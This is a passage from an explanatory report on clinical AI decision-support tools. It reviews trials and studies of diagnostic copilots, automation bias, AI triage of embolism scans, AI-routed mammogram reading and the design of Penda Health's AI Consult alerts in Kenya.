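The ALLIANCE trial (Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, medRxiv, 2026) found a much larger effect on time. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases. They first gave up to three diagnoses without help. Half then used Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for medical use in the EU, and half used their ordinary resources, such as search engines. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results before and after they used these resources.

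| Measure | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 s | 206 s |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the physicians with Prof. Valmed took less than half as long. The 10-point difference in the third row could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

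The trial's registration, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), lists its aim as testing whether the tool improves diagnosis. The tool didn't improve diagnosis, but doctors reached the same accuracy in half the time, which is useful when they are busy.

Whether the tool reduces a doctor's workload depends on how often they use it. Suppose a doctor sees 30 patients a day and looks something up for three of them. At the trial's speeds, this takes about 10 minutes with ordinary resources and 5 with the tool. If the tool is so convenient that the doctor uses it for ten patients, the searches take 16 minutes in total, even though each one takes half as long. The extra searches might be worth the time, but the trial used three cases of rare disease, so we can't infer from it how much the tool would help with ordinary patients.

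### Does a first judgement prevent automation bias?

Many designers recommend making clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They argue that a doctor who has already examined the case can compare the AI's answer with their own, and has chosen where to look without its influence. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier studies of such "cognitive forcing", which found that it reduced reliance on AI and improved performance but took longer. Most studies in this area used lay people.

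The objection to having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's output is that people dislike reversing a decision, so they may also reject good advice. The veterinary results fit this. Seeing the AI's output first made radiologists 2 points more accurate when it was right and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences are real, the effects cancel out when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. With a more accurate AI, showing its output first gives more correct answers, but this may not be worthwhile if the errors it causes are more serious than the ones it prevents.

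Making a first judgement doesn't reliably stop doctors from following bad advice either. The ALLIANCE physicians had all committed to a diagnosis first, yet MedPage Today reports that the researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance in the AI group. With the tool, the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Their final accuracy was the same as the tool's alone, as it would be if they had simply adopted its answers, though this could also be a coincidence.

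In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested whether time pressure makes doctors rely more on AI. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

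| Measure | No time limit | 10-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Weight given to the AI (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Right answer replaced by the AI's wrong one | 7% | 7% |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

For the fourth row, the researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common type of DNA test. Experts didn't switch to a wrong answer more often under the time limit, but they gave the AI more weight, and their errors were larger when they did switch to a wrong answer. Each figure in the last row comes from only 19 estimates.

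The AI reduced the average error, but not necessarily the number of wrong decisions about the DNA test. When experts moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, they corrected a mistake 29 times and made a new one 38 times. The AI may not have caused all of these switches, because people often give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart. A third round without AI would have shown how often that happens.

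How much time a first judgement adds is also uncertain. Physicians in the clinician-first group of the GPT-4 trial took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant, but all six were in the clinician-first group, so excluding them makes the comparison less fair. If the true difference is about a minute per case, a doctor with 20 complicated cases would need about 20 extra minutes.

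Recording a doctor's first judgement also lets a hospital see when the AI changes the doctor's mind and whether the change was for the better, which it can't learn from final answers alone.

### Moving urgent scans up the queue

For a patient like Anna, the most important delay may be the wait before anyone looks at the scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software meant to shorten that wait. They analysed 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism in a large US hospital system, which introduced the software between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert with the key image and a heat map.

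In practice, the alert nearly always came too late to change the order in which scans were read. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so the software mostly worked as a second reader. Radiologists took a median of 4.0 minutes to respond to an alert. In the few cases where the alert arrived before the scan was opened, it typically came about nine minutes earlier.

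| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 54,150 | 62,915 |
| Order to diagnosis, all patients | 3.57 h | 3.72 h |
| Order to diagnosis, patients with a clot | 3.23 h | 3.61 h |
| Scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that the AI seems to improve workflow. They base it on each radiologist reading about twice as many of these scans while diagnosis took about as long as before and death rates hardly changed. They describe the time from order to diagnosis as reading time, although it includes the wait for the scanner. Radiologists typically finished a report about nine minutes after opening the scan, so they could have halved their reading time without noticeably changing the time from order to diagnosis, which was more than three and a half hours.

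The number of scans per radiologist is also a poor measure of workload. Ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's job, and the figure could double just because fewer radiologists read this type of scan. In the same data, 309 radiologists signed reports before the AI was introduced and 187 afterwards, though the two periods differ in length.

Patients with a clot, whom the software was supposed to help most, waited 23 minutes longer for a diagnosis after it was introduced. The software may not have caused the increase, because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75% and the pandemic began during the rollout. The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction across hospitals to separate the AI's effect from such changes. An earlier study they cite found no reduction in reporting or turnaround times nine months after a similar tool was introduced.

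The study shows how reliance can change over the years, which an experiment lasting an afternoon can't. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully.

### Deciding how many radiologists read a mammogram

AI can reduce the total workload by changing who reads each case. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

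The trial's 2025 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* and its final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, give these figures:

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
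| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row matters because a programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, but cancers that appear between screenings are often ones the last screening missed. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it doesn't establish that AI-supported reading is better on this measure.

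Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, but their hours may have fallen by less because a reading with AI marks may take longer. This happened with chest X-rays in the eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues. Each reading would have to take 79% longer to cancel out the saving. Finding more cancers also created work elsewhere in the hospital.

The trial can't separate the effects of the routing and the display. The radiologist who read a low-risk mammogram alone knew that the AI had given it a low score. This could have been reassuring, correctly in most cases and wrongly in a few.

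### Interrupting only for serious warnings

Interrupting clinicians is the surest way to get their attention, but those who see too many unhelpful warnings start to ignore them all, which is called alert fatigue. In Anna's emergency department, Model A could interrupt the doctor only for the 50 patients in the high group, 35 of whom have a clot. Interrupting for the middle group too would flag 30 more patients with clots, but it would raise interruptions from 50 to 200 and false alarms from 15 to 135.

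A designer can instead use a quieter signal for the middle group, as in AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the notes, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks it. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. The officer has to acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

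Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how much the tool's usefulness depended on details of timing:

- The team considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.
- Acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next, unfinished part of the notes, which produced another red alert.
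- Early versions gave so many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history that the team relaxed the threshold.
- Without a green tick, officers waited in case a warning was on its way.
- The tool slowed down when many officers used it at once, so engineers rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average.

Red alerts were still common after these changes. At the start of the study, at least one part of the notes was red on its first check in about 45% of visits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer interviewed for NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, said her team may see five or six patients an hour. At that rate, an officer would get a red alert for two or three patients an hour.

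At first, the alerts had little effect. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then coached the officers, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts, and the share of their visits that started with one fell from 45% to 35%.

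In that second period, physicians who reviewed the notes without knowing which officers had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The coaching therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the display. The physicians judged only the notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

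*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same network, involving 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients in 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

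| Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Median consultation | 11 min | 11 min |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. NPR describes this adjusted estimate as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Before adjustment, the share of treatment failures was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment matters because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the group with AI and 401 to the group without it.

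Consultations were slightly longer with the tool, by about a minute at most. The notes were again better, with higher ratings for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28% of cases. Automation bias therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Officers had no extra incentives to use the tool, unlike in the earlier study.

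The trial might also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may have already learned from AI Consult's warnings. Treatment failures were also so rare that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as cutting failures in half. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

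Some of the benefit may come from the less urgent warnings. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose who seemed to have a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day, although she finds only about half of the tool's recommendations helpful.
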